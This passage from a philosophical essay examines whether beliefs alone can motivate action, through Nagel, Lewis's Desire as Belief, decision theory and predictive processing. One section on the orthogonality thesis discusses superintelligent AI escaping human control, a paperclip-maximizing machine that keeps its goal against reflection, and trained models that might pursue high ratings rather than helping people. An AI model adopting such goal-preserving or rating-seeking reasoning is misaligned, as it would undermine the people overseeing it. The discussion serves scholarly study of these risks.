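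Her own explanation is that the damage disconnects moral thinking from the brain's emotional and motivational systems. She compares it to damage to the hippocampus, which stops people forming new memories of facts and events but leaves many old ones intact. She thinks people similarly need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. This would explain why people who suffer the damage in early childhood have trouble learning moral concepts.

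If Roskies is right, the link between moral belief and motivation is a physical connection that an injury can cut. That is strong evidence against the claim that moral belief guarantees motivation. But Nagel could accept her account of the healthy brain, in which moral thinking normally sets off the systems that lead to action. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, makes a related point about research on desire in the brain. Many of Hume's opponents already agree that desires precede all normal action, so the important question is whether desires must also precede beliefs about what one ought to do. Studying patients who have lost the connection can't show which came first before the injury.

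### Whether any intelligence could have any goal

If moral beliefs can motivate whoever holds them, a machine that learned enough might learn what is good and start to pursue it. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of the subject, calls this the "motivating belief objection" to the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defines that thesis as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

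Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. If the Humean theory is true, no belief could by itself give the sand-counter a new goal, which would support his thesis. But he argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

The machine might believe that it should stop counting sand and help people, and be motivated by that belief, but keep counting because its desire to count is stronger.

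A machine might also never acquire the motivating belief, however intelligent it becomes. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, but a machine could plan superbly and still lack an ability it needs to understand them. He compares such a machine to a man in one of Derek Parfit's examples who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could be excellent at getting what he prefers, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence.

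Bostrom also suggests that someone might build a highly capable system so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. A theory about what human beliefs can do would not apply to such a system.

An opponent may reply to these suggestions that a clear belief about what is right would outweigh any desire, or that no one can predict human beings very well without understanding why cruelty is bad. *The domain of orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out many of the combinations of intelligence and goals that he thinks possible. This is correct if great intelligence brings knowledge of those truths and that knowledge always prevails over desire, but Bostrom's view survives if either condition is false.

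### Armstrong's argument from the oracle

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complicated for the agent to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The second condition excludes goals such as being stupid, because a machine that wanted this above all would not stay intelligent for long.

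Part of Armstrong's argument is that his opponents must claim that, for some goal, no efficient agent with that goal could exist. It follows that a whole society determined to build such an agent would fail, even with a million years, vast resources and great knowledge of AI. He finds this very hard to believe for most goals.

His most relevant argument concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone made a certain decision. Suppose we connect it to a less intelligent system that has some goal. The second system queries the oracle about what each available action would lead to, then takes the one that best serves its goal. Together they behave like a superintelligent agent with that goal. The river forecaster and the engineer's line of code work the same way on a small scale.

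McDowell could reply that neither part of this combination both understands what is good and ignores it. The oracle may understand what is good, but a separate system makes the choices, and that system may not understand. This reply seems right, and it protects his claim about virtuous people, but it doesn't change what the combined system will do. To block Armstrong's argument, an opponent would have to claim that nobody could build the oracle, or that it would refuse to answer.

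### Machines that reflect on their goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that skill at reaching a given goal can be combined with any goal, but they object to how people use this claim to argue that AI could destroy humanity. That argument also says that a superintelligent AI would escape human control, which Müller and Cannon think requires general intelligence like ours, only greater. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to do nothing but count sand could come to see that there are better ways to live. Müller and Cannon ask why a far more intelligent being would be unable to do the same.

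They also doubt that a system without this ability would be so dangerous. The best chess programs play far better than any human, but they have no information about the world outside the board.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals and still keep them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually lead to fewer, so it keeps its original goal.

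In one of the exceptions Häggström describes, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. It also offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first machine agrees. The first machine then gives up its paperclip goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

Häggström also answers the suggestion that such a machine would be unable to think about ethics. A superintelligent machine that wants only to win at Go can consider whether killing people is bad. But if "bad" just means "leading to fewer wins", it will conclude that killing people is not bad in itself. Greater intelligence can make a machine less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström recognises that the machine's conclusion about killing depends on what "bad" means.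 If moral claims are true or false independently of anyone's goals, the machine might discover that killing people really is bad. Nagel and McDowell disagree with the Humeans about whether such a discovery could move it.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't come to see that another goal was more worthwhile and switch to it. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must have been all along to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This reply resembles the Humean's habit of finding a desire behind every action. If we may redescribe a machine's original goal whenever it changes course, no machine could count as having changed its final goal through reflection.

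Other philosophers think that reasoning might lead a superintelligence towards morality. David Chalmers raised the possibility in 2010. On a view associated with Kant, fully rational beings would be moral, so machines might become morally better as they became more intelligent. Chalmers did not rely on this view, and Müller and Cannon note that he accepts that a superintelligence with purely instrumental abilities is possible. Steve Petersen later argued that complex goals are too hard to program in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn them, which would involve reasoning about what its goals should be. He thinks such reasoning could become ethical, because a very intelligent being would see no sharp distinction between its own goals and those of others. A Humean would ask why seeing this should make it care about others' goals.

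Petersen's argument applies to machines that have to work out their goals, but it doesn't show that every intelligent machine must do so. An oracle combined with a simple chooser could have a fixed goal that neither part ever examines.

### Possible, likely and actual

Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support the claim that a highly intelligent system with a harmful or pointless goal is possible. They don't show that such a system is likely, though people sometimes use the orthogonality thesis as if it showed this, perhaps because statisticians call uncorrelated variables "orthogonal".

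Whether such systems are likely depends on who builds them and how. Armstrong says that real designers will aim for a small range of goals, though they may miss, or succeed and find that the goal wasn't what they wanted. He concludes that the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal, such as counting sand, than to give it human values. He adds in a footnote that his thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one liked. These claims about engineering could be wrong even if Hume was right about motivation.

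The orthogonality thesis leaves open which goals, if any, current training methods produce. If developers train a language model to predict text and then reward it for answers that people find helpful, it might come to pursue helping people, or getting high ratings, or nothing that we would call a goal. We would have to study the training and the model to find out which.

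## Belief and desire in decision theory

Decision theorists represent belief and desire with separate numbers. An agent's probability for something, from 0 to 1, measures how likely she thinks it is. Her utility for an outcome measures how much she wants it, with negative numbers for outcomes she wants to avoid. To find the expected utility of an action, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if she takes that action and add up the results. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

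### The gate in numbers

Suppose the river forecaster gives a flood in the town a probability of 0.8 if the gate is shut and 0.1 if it is open. The engineer sets the utility of a dry town at 0 and of a flood at −100. Leaving the gate shut has an expected utility of 0.8 × −100 = −80, and opening it has one of 0.1 × −100 = −10, so the system opens the gate. If she sets the utility of a flood at +100, the expected utilities become 80 and 10, and the system keeps the gate shut. If she sets it at 0, both are 0 and the system has no preference.

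If u is the utility of a flood, the expected utility of opening the gate exceeds that of shutting it by (0.1 − 0.8) × u, or −0.7u. The forecaster supplies the −0.7. With better instruments it might put the probabilities at 0.01 and 0.99, making the difference −0.98u, and with perfect foresight the difference would be −u. In every case the system opens the gate if u is negative and shuts it if u is positive. If u is 0, the two options have equal expected utility however accurate the forecast, so the system has no preference.

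A better forecast can change the decision of a system that already has utilities. Suppose opening the gate always ruins the hay on the meadows, and the engineer gives this a utility of −20. Opening the gate now scores −30, which is still better than the −80 for leaving it shut. Then the storm veers away, and the probability of a flood drops to 0.1 with the gate shut and 0.01 with it open. Shutting the gate scores −10 and opening it scores −21, so the system leaves it shut. The new forecast changes the decision only under some trade-offs between hay and shops. A system that gave the loss of the hay a utility below −70 would have left the gate shut under the original forecast too, even though the town would probably have flooded.

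Even if the system also forecast, correctly, that the shopkeeper would choose −100 and the farmer +100, it would still need a rule about whose number to use. But if desires were beliefs about what is good or bad, a good enough forecaster could get its utilities from its own forecasts.

### Desire as a degree of belief

In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), David Lewis tried to show that desires cannot be beliefs of this kind. In his example, your philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your friend and would be a pleasant colleague. Meane would not, but he is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe it would be good, all things considered, for him to get the job. Lewis's opponent says that a belief about what is good has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are "cold", like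 Hume's calm passions, and that you had a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

The opponent may answer that this cold desire is nothing more than the belief. Lewis turned that answer into an equation. Let A be a proposition, such as that Meane gets the job, and let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A would be good. The thesis he called Desire as Belief holds that, for any rational agent,

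V(A) = P(A°),

where V(A) is how much she desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(A°) is her probability that A would be good. If you are 90 per cent sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, you desire it to degree 0.9. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, quote Lewis as saying that he would not distinguish this thesis from the claim that some states are both beliefs and desires, which other philosophers call besires.

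Lewis used the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* appeared in 1965. Jeffrey assigned a value to every proposition, and not only to complete outcomes. The value of A is the average value of the ways in which A might be true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true:

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ).

Here the Sᵢ are possibilities of which exactly one is true, and P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of Sᵢ given A, which is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A. For example, the value of Meane's getting the job is an average of the value of his turning out helpful and the value of his turning out a nuisance.

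### How learning breaks the equation

In a sequel from 1996, *Desire as belief II*, Lewis gave a simpler version of his argument:

1. Learning that A is true does not change the value of A. That value was already an average over the ways A could be true, and learning A leaves their relative probabilities as they were. Later writers call this assumption Invariance.
2. When a rational agent learns A, her probability for A° becomes P(A° | A). This is the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence.
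3. If V(A) equals her probability for A° both before and after she learns A, then P(A°) must equal P(A° | A).

In other words, A and A° must be probabilistically independent, so that learning A makes A° neither more nor less likely. A rational agent could start with such probabilities, but some possible evidence would make A and A° dependent. Suppose you think all four combinations of A and A° are equally likely. A colleague who knows everything about the appointment then tells you only that at least one of A and A° is true.

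| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the colleague spoke, the probability of A° was 1/2, both unconditionally and given A. Afterwards, A° is true in two of the three remaining cases, so its probability is 2/3. A is also true in two of the three, and A° is true in one of those two, so the probability of A° given A is still 1/2. The equation now requires you to desire Meane's appointment to degree 2/3, but together with Invariance it also requires you to desire it to degree 1/2.

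If the colleague had said instead that A and A° are not both true, A° would have a probability of 1/3 overall and 0 given A. Hájek and Pettit point out that the gaps can be large and in either direction, so the thesis still fails if we weaken it to say that desire is nearly equal or proportional to belief. The exceptions are trivial, as when the agent is already certain whether A would be good. Lewis concluded that we should give up Desire as Belief and keep the Bayesian rule.

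### Putting the supposition into the equation

In the example, the probability of A° given A stays at 1/2 throughout. In *Defending desire-as-belief*, Price (1989) proposed that a rational agent's desire for A equals this conditional probability, so V(A) = P(A° | A). Learning A cannot make this equation false, because the probability is already conditional on A.

Douglas Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's reply. Lewis thought Price's equation amounted to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. But then any two rational people with the same evidence and the same starting probabilities would want the same things. Lewis had been testing a milder view, on which reason connects each person's desires with her beliefs but allows people to differ, and he did not try to refute the stronger view.

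Campbell answers that G could be a different proposition for each agent. This allows rational people to want different things, but it requires an explanation of why a particular proposition is the measure of goodness for a particular person. A Humean will say that the person's desires make it so.

Campbell also thinks Lewis's argument begs the question. He derives from Desire as Belief itself that the probability of A° must always equal the probability that something good happens given A. If so, A and A° cannot vary freely in the way the table assumes. Lewis could respond with his earlier work, which purports to show that no proposition's probability could always match a conditional probability in this way. Campbell notes that this earlier result is controversial, and that Lewis would then be offering a new argument against the thesis rather than defending the old one.

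### Degrees of goodness

Lewis's equation has another fault, unrelated to learning. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, imagine that you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the equation your desire to save her is close to 1. But you find saving both of them about twice as desirable as saving one, so your desire to save both would have to be close to 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. If six friends fell in and you found saving all of them about six times as desirable as saving one, your probability that it would be good to save any one of them could be no higher than about 1/6.

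The trouble is that the equation recognises only two levels of goodness, good and not good. According to Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, a rational person desires something as much as she expects it to be good, allowing for degrees. Her desire for A is

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A),

where Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. You can then be nearly certain that saving Ann would be good to degree 10 and that saving both would be good to degree 20. In the same way, a river forecaster that was 90 per cent sure that a flood would be bad to degree 100, and otherwise thought it would be good to degree 50, could calculate a utility for the flood of −90 + 5 = −85.

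Broome gives up using the equation to decide between Hume and his opponents. He thinks both sides should accept it, since both can agree that we should desire what we expect to be good. They disagree about what makes something good, which Humeans think is ultimately people's desires. Broome's thesis may also be less secure than it looks, because Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

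### Changing the decision theory

*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (Byrne and Hájek, 1997) describes three ways to escape Lewis's argument. One is to adopt causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about, whereas Jeffrey's theory also counts what the action is evidence for.

The two theories give different results in Newcomb's problem. A closed box holds either a million dollars or nothing, and an open box holds a thousand. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose you think there is an even chance that the million is there. Your choice can't change what is in the box, so a causal decision theorist values taking both at 500,000 + 1,000 dollars. If you then learn that you are going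 to take both, you will be almost sure that the closed box is empty, and the value of taking both falls to little more than a thousand dollars. Learning that a proposition is true has changed its value, so Invariance is false in this theory, and Lewis's argument fails there because it depends on Invariance.

Moving to causal decision theory does not solve the problem with Ann and Bob, because a causal decision theorist will also think that saving both is about twice as good as saving one. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that simple causal versions of Desire as Belief fail too.

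Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the refutation might apply only to "hyper-idealised" rational agents. An opponent of Hume who used this defence would have to explain why his own claim about rational people stops being true when they become perfectly rational. Alternatively, he could deny that decision theory can express his view. That would protect the view from Lewis's argument, but he would then need to state it precisely in some other way.

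### Letting "good" shift

Hájek and Pettit note that Lewis held the proposition A° fixed while the agent's probabilities changed. They suggest that the content of A° might depend on the agent's state of mind, much as the content of "I am hungry" depends on who says it. On a view G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who says that Meane's appointment would be good is saying that she approves of it. After your colleague's announcement, "it would be good" might express a different proposition, whose probability again matches your desire.

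Lewis foresaw this and thought it was too easy. For almost any degree of desire, some proposition happens to have the same probability, but it may have nothing to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that an easy solution can still work. They also argue that some serious ethical theories do tie the content of evaluative words to the agent. For example, a consequentialist may say that the right act for a person is the one that does the most good by that person's own probability estimates.

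On this view, people no longer seem to contradict each other. If I say that hiring Meane would be good and you say that it wouldn't, each of us has only reported an attitude, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit answer that if we assume our minds work in similar ways, a difference in attitude is a sign that one of us has gone wrong, so we still have something to discuss. This answer works better for estimates of probability than for approval. Two people who want the same things but estimate the risks differently may well be missing information, but the shopkeeper and the farmer could have the same information and still disapprove of different floods.

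### Keeping facts and values apart

The colleague's announcement mixes a fact about the appointment with a claim about what would be good. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate the two. They describe each possible world by a state of the facts and a state of the values, and multiply the probabilities of the two states to get the probability of the world. Learning a fact then never changes the probability of a purely evaluative claim. So if A is purely factual and A° purely evaluative, they stay independent whatever facts the agent learns, and the equation holds without contradiction.

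The multiplication rule is hard to accept in general, because facts often seem to be evidence about values. Suppose a friend whose judgement you trust tells you that hiring Meane would be good. Her saying so is a fact, so under the rule it could not make you more confident that she is right. Bradley and List claim only that the thesis is consistent when values are independent of facts, not that they always are.

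Bradley and List say we should doubt Invariance, the claim that learning A never changes the desire for A, when A is correlated with A's being desirable. Learning A is then evidence about whether A is good, so it can change how much we value A. They list three claims that cannot all be true: that desire always matches belief about what is desirable, that Invariance holds, and that A is sometimes correlated with A's being desirable. Humeans reject the first, while their opponents may reject either of the others.

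Bradley and Stefánsson go further and reject Invariance altogether, as *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (Stefánsson 2014) did. On a common interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is how welcome the news that it is true would be. If you are already certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is no news, so the value of that proposition is zero. In general, when you learn A, the value of A moves to the neutral point on the scale.

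Wolfgang Schwarz replies that Invariance follows from Jeffrey's own account. If we hold fixed the value of each possible world, learning A cannot change the average value of the worlds where A is true. Schwarz keeps the zero point of value fixed, while Stefánsson moves it each time the agent learns something. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that the ranking of worlds stays the same and only the numbers change. But if those numbers have to equal probabilities, then when you learn that the town has stayed dry and your desire for this moves to neutral, your confidence that it is good must move to the same neutral figure. Yet most people would say that they are as sure as ever that a dry town is good, and are merely no longer hoping for one.

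### Which view Lewis's result affects

Lewis wrote that he was defending Hume against "one sort of opponent". This opponent holds that each proposition A has a fixed partner A°, and that every rational agent's degree of desire for A matches her probability for A°, whatever she learns. Lewis's proof refutes that view if Invariance and the Bayesian rule are both correct.

Nagel and McDowell don't claim that the strength of a desire must match the degree of a belief. The woman who is moving to Rome may be quite certain that she has a reason to learn Italian and only mildly inclined to sign up for lessons. Nagel claims that recognising the reason can be enough to move her, and a proof about matching degrees doesn't refute that.

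Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a Humean might accept Desire as Belief too. She could interpret A° as the claim that A would satisfy her considered desires, and say that a rational person desires A to the extent that she believes A°. Smith, for instance, allowed that rationality might require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs, although the two are separate states. If Lewis's proof works, it counts against this Humean as much as against her opponents.

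A version that survived, such as Broome's, would describe only how a rational agent's desires relate to her estimates of goodness. It would not explain how beliefs move anyone to act.

### Trading probability against utility

So far we have assumed that an agent has definite probabilities and utilities. Decision theorists often work in the other direction, starting with an agent's preferences and finding numbers that fit them. In the theory that Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, the preferences do not settle both sets of numbers. If P and V fit an agent's preferences, so do

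P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

for any constants a, b, c and d such that ad − bc is greater than 0 and cV(A) + d is greater than 0 for every proposition A. We can choose the constants so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Because V′ rises whenever V does, the agent ranks all propositions in the same order as before.

If c is 0, the formula only changes the zero point and the unit of utility, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. If c is not 0, it also changes the probabilities. In the gate example, a flood has a utility of −100 and a dry town has a utility of 0. Jeffrey's theory also gives probabilities to the agent's own actions, so suppose that opening and shutting the gate each start at 1/2. Setting a = 6, b = 0, c = −0.05 and d = 1 multiplies the probability of every possibility that includes a flood by 6 and leaves the others unchanged. After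 we scale the results to add up to 1, a flood has a probability of 0.96 if the gate is shut and 0.4 if it is open. The utilities are still −100 and 0. Shutting the gate now scores −96 and opening it scores −40, so the system still opens the gate. Its preferences therefore fit both a good forecaster that gives a flood a probability of 0.8 with the gate shut and a gloomier one that gives it 0.96.

Abram Demski explains the formula with a diagram in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, an online post based on an idea of Scott Garrabrant's. He plots each event as an arrow, with its probability P on the horizontal axis and P × V on the vertical axis, so the arrow's slope is the event's value V. If two events cannot both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their two arrows. The formula describes how we can stretch, slant or rotate the whole diagram without changing the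 order of the slopes, provided that we don't reflect it and that every arrow still points to the right.

In Demski's example, a traveller must take the left or the right path and thinks two worlds equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth +1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth +0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. Going left is better on average. Demski then rotates the diagram by 30 degrees. The gap in value between the two paths in Left World grows from 2 to about 4. The traveller now appears to believe that going left is evidence of being in Right World, but he still goes left.

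Some commenters on the post suspected a mathematical trick and asked why the transformed numbers should be called probabilities. One preferred to derive probabilities first, from the conditions for coherent belief, and introduce utility afterwards. Demski acknowledges that other sets of axioms rule out the rotation, though he regards them as "cheating". In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for instance, the agent chooses among gambles whose probabilities are given in advance. Jeffrey's theory also rules out the rotation if the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because cV(A) + d can then be positive for every A only if c is 0.

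We can often learn a system's probabilities without relying on its preferences. The engineer can read the 0.8 on the forecaster's display and check it against the river's record. Jeffrey and Bolker's result only rules out recovering that figure from preferences alone. The next section discusses some theories of the brain that mix probabilities and preferences more thoroughly, by writing preferences themselves as probabilities.

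### Planner and reward

An observer on the bank usually lacks even a full set of preferences, since he sees only what the gate does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives the value of each outcome, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner chooses whatever earns the most reward, but real agents make mistakes, so the observer has to infer the planner as well as the reward function.

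He cannot do this from behaviour alone. Suppose he has watched the gate for years and knows exactly when it opens. The gate may have a competent planner and a reward for keeping the town dry. It may instead have a reward for flooding the town and a planner that always picks the worst available action, which would open and shut the gate at the same moments. Or its planner may follow a fixed rule regardless of the reward, which could then be anything. All these combinations produce the same behaviour in every possible situation, so watching for longer won't help.

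The observer cannot rule out the perverse planner by choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do. A planner that minimises reward takes hardly any longer to describe than one that maximises it, and a fixed rule may be simpler than either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs further assumptions about the agent, which he cannot get from its behaviour. We make such assumptions about people constantly. When a beginner loses at chess, we suppose that she wanted to win and played badly, rather than that she wanted to lose and played brilliantly, because we know roughly how well beginners play. We have less reason to trust such assumptions about an unfamiliar machine.

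In decision theory, belief and desire have distinct roles, and neither can replace the other. But an observer may not be able to tell from a system's behaviour which of its parts plays which role. If the engineer built the gate from a forecaster and a list of utilities, the observer can open the casing and find them in separate files. If she instead trained a single network by reinforcement learning, he may find no part that only forecasts outcomes or only values them.

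## Predictions that bring about what they predict

The engineer needed both a probability and a utility for each outcome to run the sluice gate. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think the brain needs only probabilities. According to them, a thirsty woman walks to the tap because her brain predicts that she is drinking, and she moves to make the prediction true. She has no desire for water in addition to her beliefs about where to find it. If they are right, predictions can move an agent without a desire, and the Humean theory is false of human beings.

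A published forecast can also bring about what it predicts, as when a warning that a bank may fail leads its customers to withdraw their savings. So a machine that only makes forecasts might come to steer events, even though nobody gave it a preference about them.

### Two ways to remove an error

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe the theory of predictive processing in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. The brain constantly predicts the signals that will arrive from the senses and compares its predictions with the signals that do arrive. It then tries to reduce the difference, called the prediction error. It can revise the prediction, as when a woman who expects an empty kitchen sees her brother in it. It can also change the signals by acting. When she raises her arm, her brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already up, and reflexes contract the muscles until those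 sensations arrive. Theorists call the combined process active inference.

Whether the brain revises its prediction or acts depends on precision, the weight it gives to a prediction or a signal. Suppose a lizard's brain predicts a body temperature of 35 degrees while its sensors register 25. In the simplest model, the lizard's new estimate is an average of the two, weighted by their precisions. If the sensors have nine times the weight of the prediction, the estimate falls to 26, and the lizard has in effect accepted that it is cold. If the prediction has nine times the weight, the estimate falls only to 34. The sensors still register 25, and the lizard can close most of the remaining gap only by moving into the sun.

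The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the mathematical framework, holds that organisms minimise a quantity called free energy. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, which here means how improbable the organism's sensations are according to its own model of the world. An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to know every hidden cause of its sensations, so it reduces free energy instead.

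### Preferences written as probabilities

A lizard that plans ahead has to compare courses of action it has not yet tried. In models that Friston and others introduced in 2015, an agent compares them by the free energy it expects from each. The comparison requires preferred outcomes, which the models represent as a probability distribution over what the agent will observe.

A simple formula turns utilities into such a distribution:

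p(o) = exp(u(o)) / Z.

Here u(o) is the utility of outcome o, and Z is the sum of exp(u) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose being cold has a utility of 0 for the lizard and being warm has a utility of 3. Since exp(0) is 1 and exp(3) is about 20.1, Z is about 21.1, and warmth gets a probability of 20.1/21.1, or about 0.95. The calculation doesn't take the weather into account, so the lizard "expects" to be warm with a probability of 0.95 even on a freezing night.

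Junker and colleagues divide expected free energy into two terms, ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is lower for actions that will clear up more of the agent's uncertainty. Risk measures how far the outcomes it really anticipates from an action are from the preferred ones. The usual measure of this distance is

risk = Σ q(o) ln(q(o)/p(o)),

where q(o) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action. Suppose the lizard has a 0.9 chance of being warm if it moves to a sunny rock and a 0.1 chance if it stays in the shade. The risk is about 0.02 for moving and 2.42 for staying, so, leaving ambiguity aside, the lizard moves. The gap between them is 2.4, which is also the difference in expected utility (0.8 × 3).

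The two methods can lead to different choices, because the lizard tries to match a distribution, whereas an agent in decision theory maximises average utility. A heated cage that made warmth certain would have a risk of about 0.05, so this lizard would choose the rock. If it instead maximised average utility, and warmth had a utility of 4, it would choose the cage.

We can also run the formula backwards. The logarithm of 0.95 minus the logarithm of 0.05 is about 3, the original difference in utility. The new notation therefore preserves all the information the utilities contained about the lizard's preferences, apart from an arbitrary zero point.

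### The claim that desire disappears

Andy Clark thinks this is more than a change of notation. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), he argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape the brain's predictions, and that "a single construct" serves as both belief and desire. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark likewise find "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Everything the brain uses to guide action would then be something like a besire, a state that is both a belief and a desire.

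Michael Smith objected that a besire would have to both fade and persist in the face of contrary evidence. Clark can answer that the same kind of state fades when it has low precision and persists when it has high precision. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe direction of fit as a constant negotiation. A child may expect to be brilliant at mathematics and work to live up to that expectation. If she finds she isn't very good at it, she may revise the expectation, which has then changed from something like a goal into something like a belief. In a hunger striker, expectations that come from a political cause temporarily outweigh the body's predictions of food.

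They think people have to be too optimistic in order to act at all. A starving animal keeps predicting normal blood sugar, and this mistaken prediction makes it look for food. They add that depression seems to go with greater realism and weaker motivation. The clinical studies Bromwich cited cast doubt on whether depressed people are more realistic. But if accurate people are less motivated, that gives little reason to think accurate belief moves everyone else.

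### The dark room

An animal that wanted only to avoid prediction errors could find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing would surprise it. Most animals do not do this.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the difficulty as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist replies that surprise depends on what an animal expects, given its model. Sensations in a dark room vary little, so their entropy H(s), a measure of their unpredictability, is low. But the animal minimises H(s | m), its average surprise given its model m. If evolution has given it a model in which there is light, food and company, an empty dark room will surprise it and it will leave. Some cave-dwelling animals stay in the dark because their models fit caves.

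The information theorist worries that this makes the theory true by definition. If we can give an animal any model we like, we can always choose one that makes its behaviour unsurprising. If its model contains only the statistics of its sensations, the theory implies that it will go to the dark room. The physicist in Friston and colleagues' paper accepts some circularity and compares it to that of natural selection, where animals exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist.

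Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, worry that self-prediction has no explanatory force because it can explain anything a person does. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger in them, then presumably they dance because they predict that they won't stand still. Noam Chomsky raised the same objection against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who explained all behaviour by reinforcement and said that people who talk to themselves are reinforcing themselves.

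Hunger doesn't solve the problem. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says he could easily predict his hunger if he lay with his eyes shut, since he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, reply that an animal must reduce error over the long run. Exploring the world outside the room causes errors now but improves later predictions, so expected free energy includes a reward for gaining information. This explains curiosity well, but it works less well for a person who plays a favourite song for the hundredth time, or for the terminally ill patient whom Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, imagine taking one last exciting trip. Neither would get much better at predicting. Seth and colleagues accept that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They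 regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses rather than as a hypothesis itself.

Sun and Firestone also object to the appeal to optimism. An ascetic's optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation, while someone else's is a feast with friends. Each prediction is optimistic because it predicts what that person wants, so Sun and Firestone think the explanation relies on the desires it was supposed to replace.

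Clark and Friston could drop "optimistic" and list each person's high-precision predictions. The lists wouldn't mention desires, but the ascetic's would include meditation and the other person's would include a feast. The dark room therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it does show that skill at prediction doesn't explain why an animal leaves. A human being would leave a cave where a bat would stay, even if their expectations of how it will look and sound tomorrow were equally accurate.

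### Why act instead of revising?

Clark describes a person's desire to drink a glass of water as a prediction that she is already drinking it. The resulting prediction errors disappear once she drinks. But as Sun and Firestone point out, they would also disappear if she changed the prediction, which would be easier than getting a glass of water.

The usual answer is that some predictions are so precise that evidence can't change them. Klein argues that this leads to a dilemma, which Junker and colleagues illustrate with the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If the woman can revise this prediction, going thirsty on a long walk counts as evidence against it, and she may conclude that she doesn't drink when she is thirsty. If she can't revise it, she will go on drinking after she learns that the water is contaminated. We could add "unless the water is contaminated", but we would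 then need exceptions for fasts, hunger strikes and countless other circumstances, and it is hard to see how they could all have been there from the start. A Humean can say that the woman updates her beliefs about the water and no longer wants to drink it.

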